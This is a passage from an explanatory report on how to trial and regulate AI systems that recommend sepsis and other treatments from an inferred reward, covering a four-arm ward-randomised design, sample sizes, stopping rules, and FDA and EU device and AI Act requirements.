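Many of the clinicians in the sepsis study wanted credible evidence before they would trust such a system, and some suggested a randomised trial. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that clinicians won't follow the advice until a trial supports it, but a trial can't show a benefit if they don't follow the advice. A trial can still measure the effect of offering advice, which is what a hospital needs to know before buying a system.

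To test the argument for steering, a trial could assign hospital wards at random to four groups:

| Group | What clinicians see | What it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Usual care | The patient's data, with no recommendation | Whether advice helps at all |
| Common practice | The most common treatment for similar patients | Whether an inferred reward adds anything to copying |
| Inferred reward | The treatment that maximises the inferred reward | Whether steering improves care |
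| Alternative reward | The treatment favoured by trial evidence and patients' stated priorities | Whether another source of reward does better |

Assigning whole wards instead of individual patients prevents doctors from applying advice about one patient to another in a different group, but it makes the trial larger. A trial that assigned individual patients would need about 4,700 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 15% to 13%. If each ward treats 100 patients whose outcomes are slightly correlated (0.01), that rises to about 9,400, or more than 37,000 across four groups. The CLOVERS trial had 1,563 patients. If clinicians followed only half the advice, the effect would be about half as large and the trial would need roughly four times as many patients. It would therefore make sense to start with two groups and enrol only patients for whom the systems disagree.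 *Implementation of machine learning in the clinic* (Hong, Eclov and colleagues, 2022) discusses the practical challenges of a randomised study of machine learning in patients having radiotherapy.

Researchers should choose the outcomes with former patients and their families before the trial starts. Survival at 90 days would probably be one. Patients might also care about returning home, living independently, spending less time on machines and receiving the kind of care they wanted. Researchers could also record the inferred reward to see whether it tracks these outcomes, but they shouldn't use it to judge whether the trial succeeded.

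An independent committee would need rules for stopping early, and it should require less evidence of harm than of benefit. After 3,000 patients in each group, chance alone would typically produce a difference in death rates of about 1.3 percentage points. The committee might stop a group for harm if its death rate were 2.6 points above that of usual care (twice the chance difference), but stop for benefit only if it were 3.9 points below (three times). The committee should also pause the system immediately if the system recommends a treatment that experts listed in advance as hazardous. Before the trial, the system could run for a few months while clinicians check its recommendations and nobody acts on them.

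### What regulators require

In the United States, a law passed in 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the Food and Drug Administration interprets the exemption, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation on the same guidance, goes through the conditions. The software must meet all four:

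- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors.
- It works with medical information such as symptoms, certain test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without replacing their judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software can meet these conditions if it ranks several treatments, but not if it recommends only one. The FDA says it won't enforce the device rules against software that recommends one treatment if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that developers have to judge when this applies, which leaves the exception's scope unclear. Steering matters most when several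 treatments are reasonable, so a system that uses an inferred reward to pick one of them seems to fall outside the exception.

Urgency also affects whether the FDA treats software as a device. The agency reasons that people rely more on automated suggestions when they have no time to consider other information, and it classes software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device. A system that recommends vasopressor doses in septic shock would almost certainly be a device too, but a ranked list of arthritis drugs might not be.

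The FDA also recommends that exempt software come with a plain-language account of how the algorithm works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. The recommendations don't specifically mention the trade-offs in a reward, but a doctor can hardly review the basis for a ranking without knowing, for example, how many bleeds it counts as equal to one stroke.

European rules depend more on how much harm a wrong decision could do. The medical device regulation, as quoted by the Johner Institute, puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A system for dosing drugs in sepsis would therefore seem to belong in class III.

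The EU's AI Act will add obligations. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that medical devices with AI remain in the Act's high-risk category, although the European Commission has proposed making device law the main framework for them. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to the European Parliament, the high-risk obligations will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.
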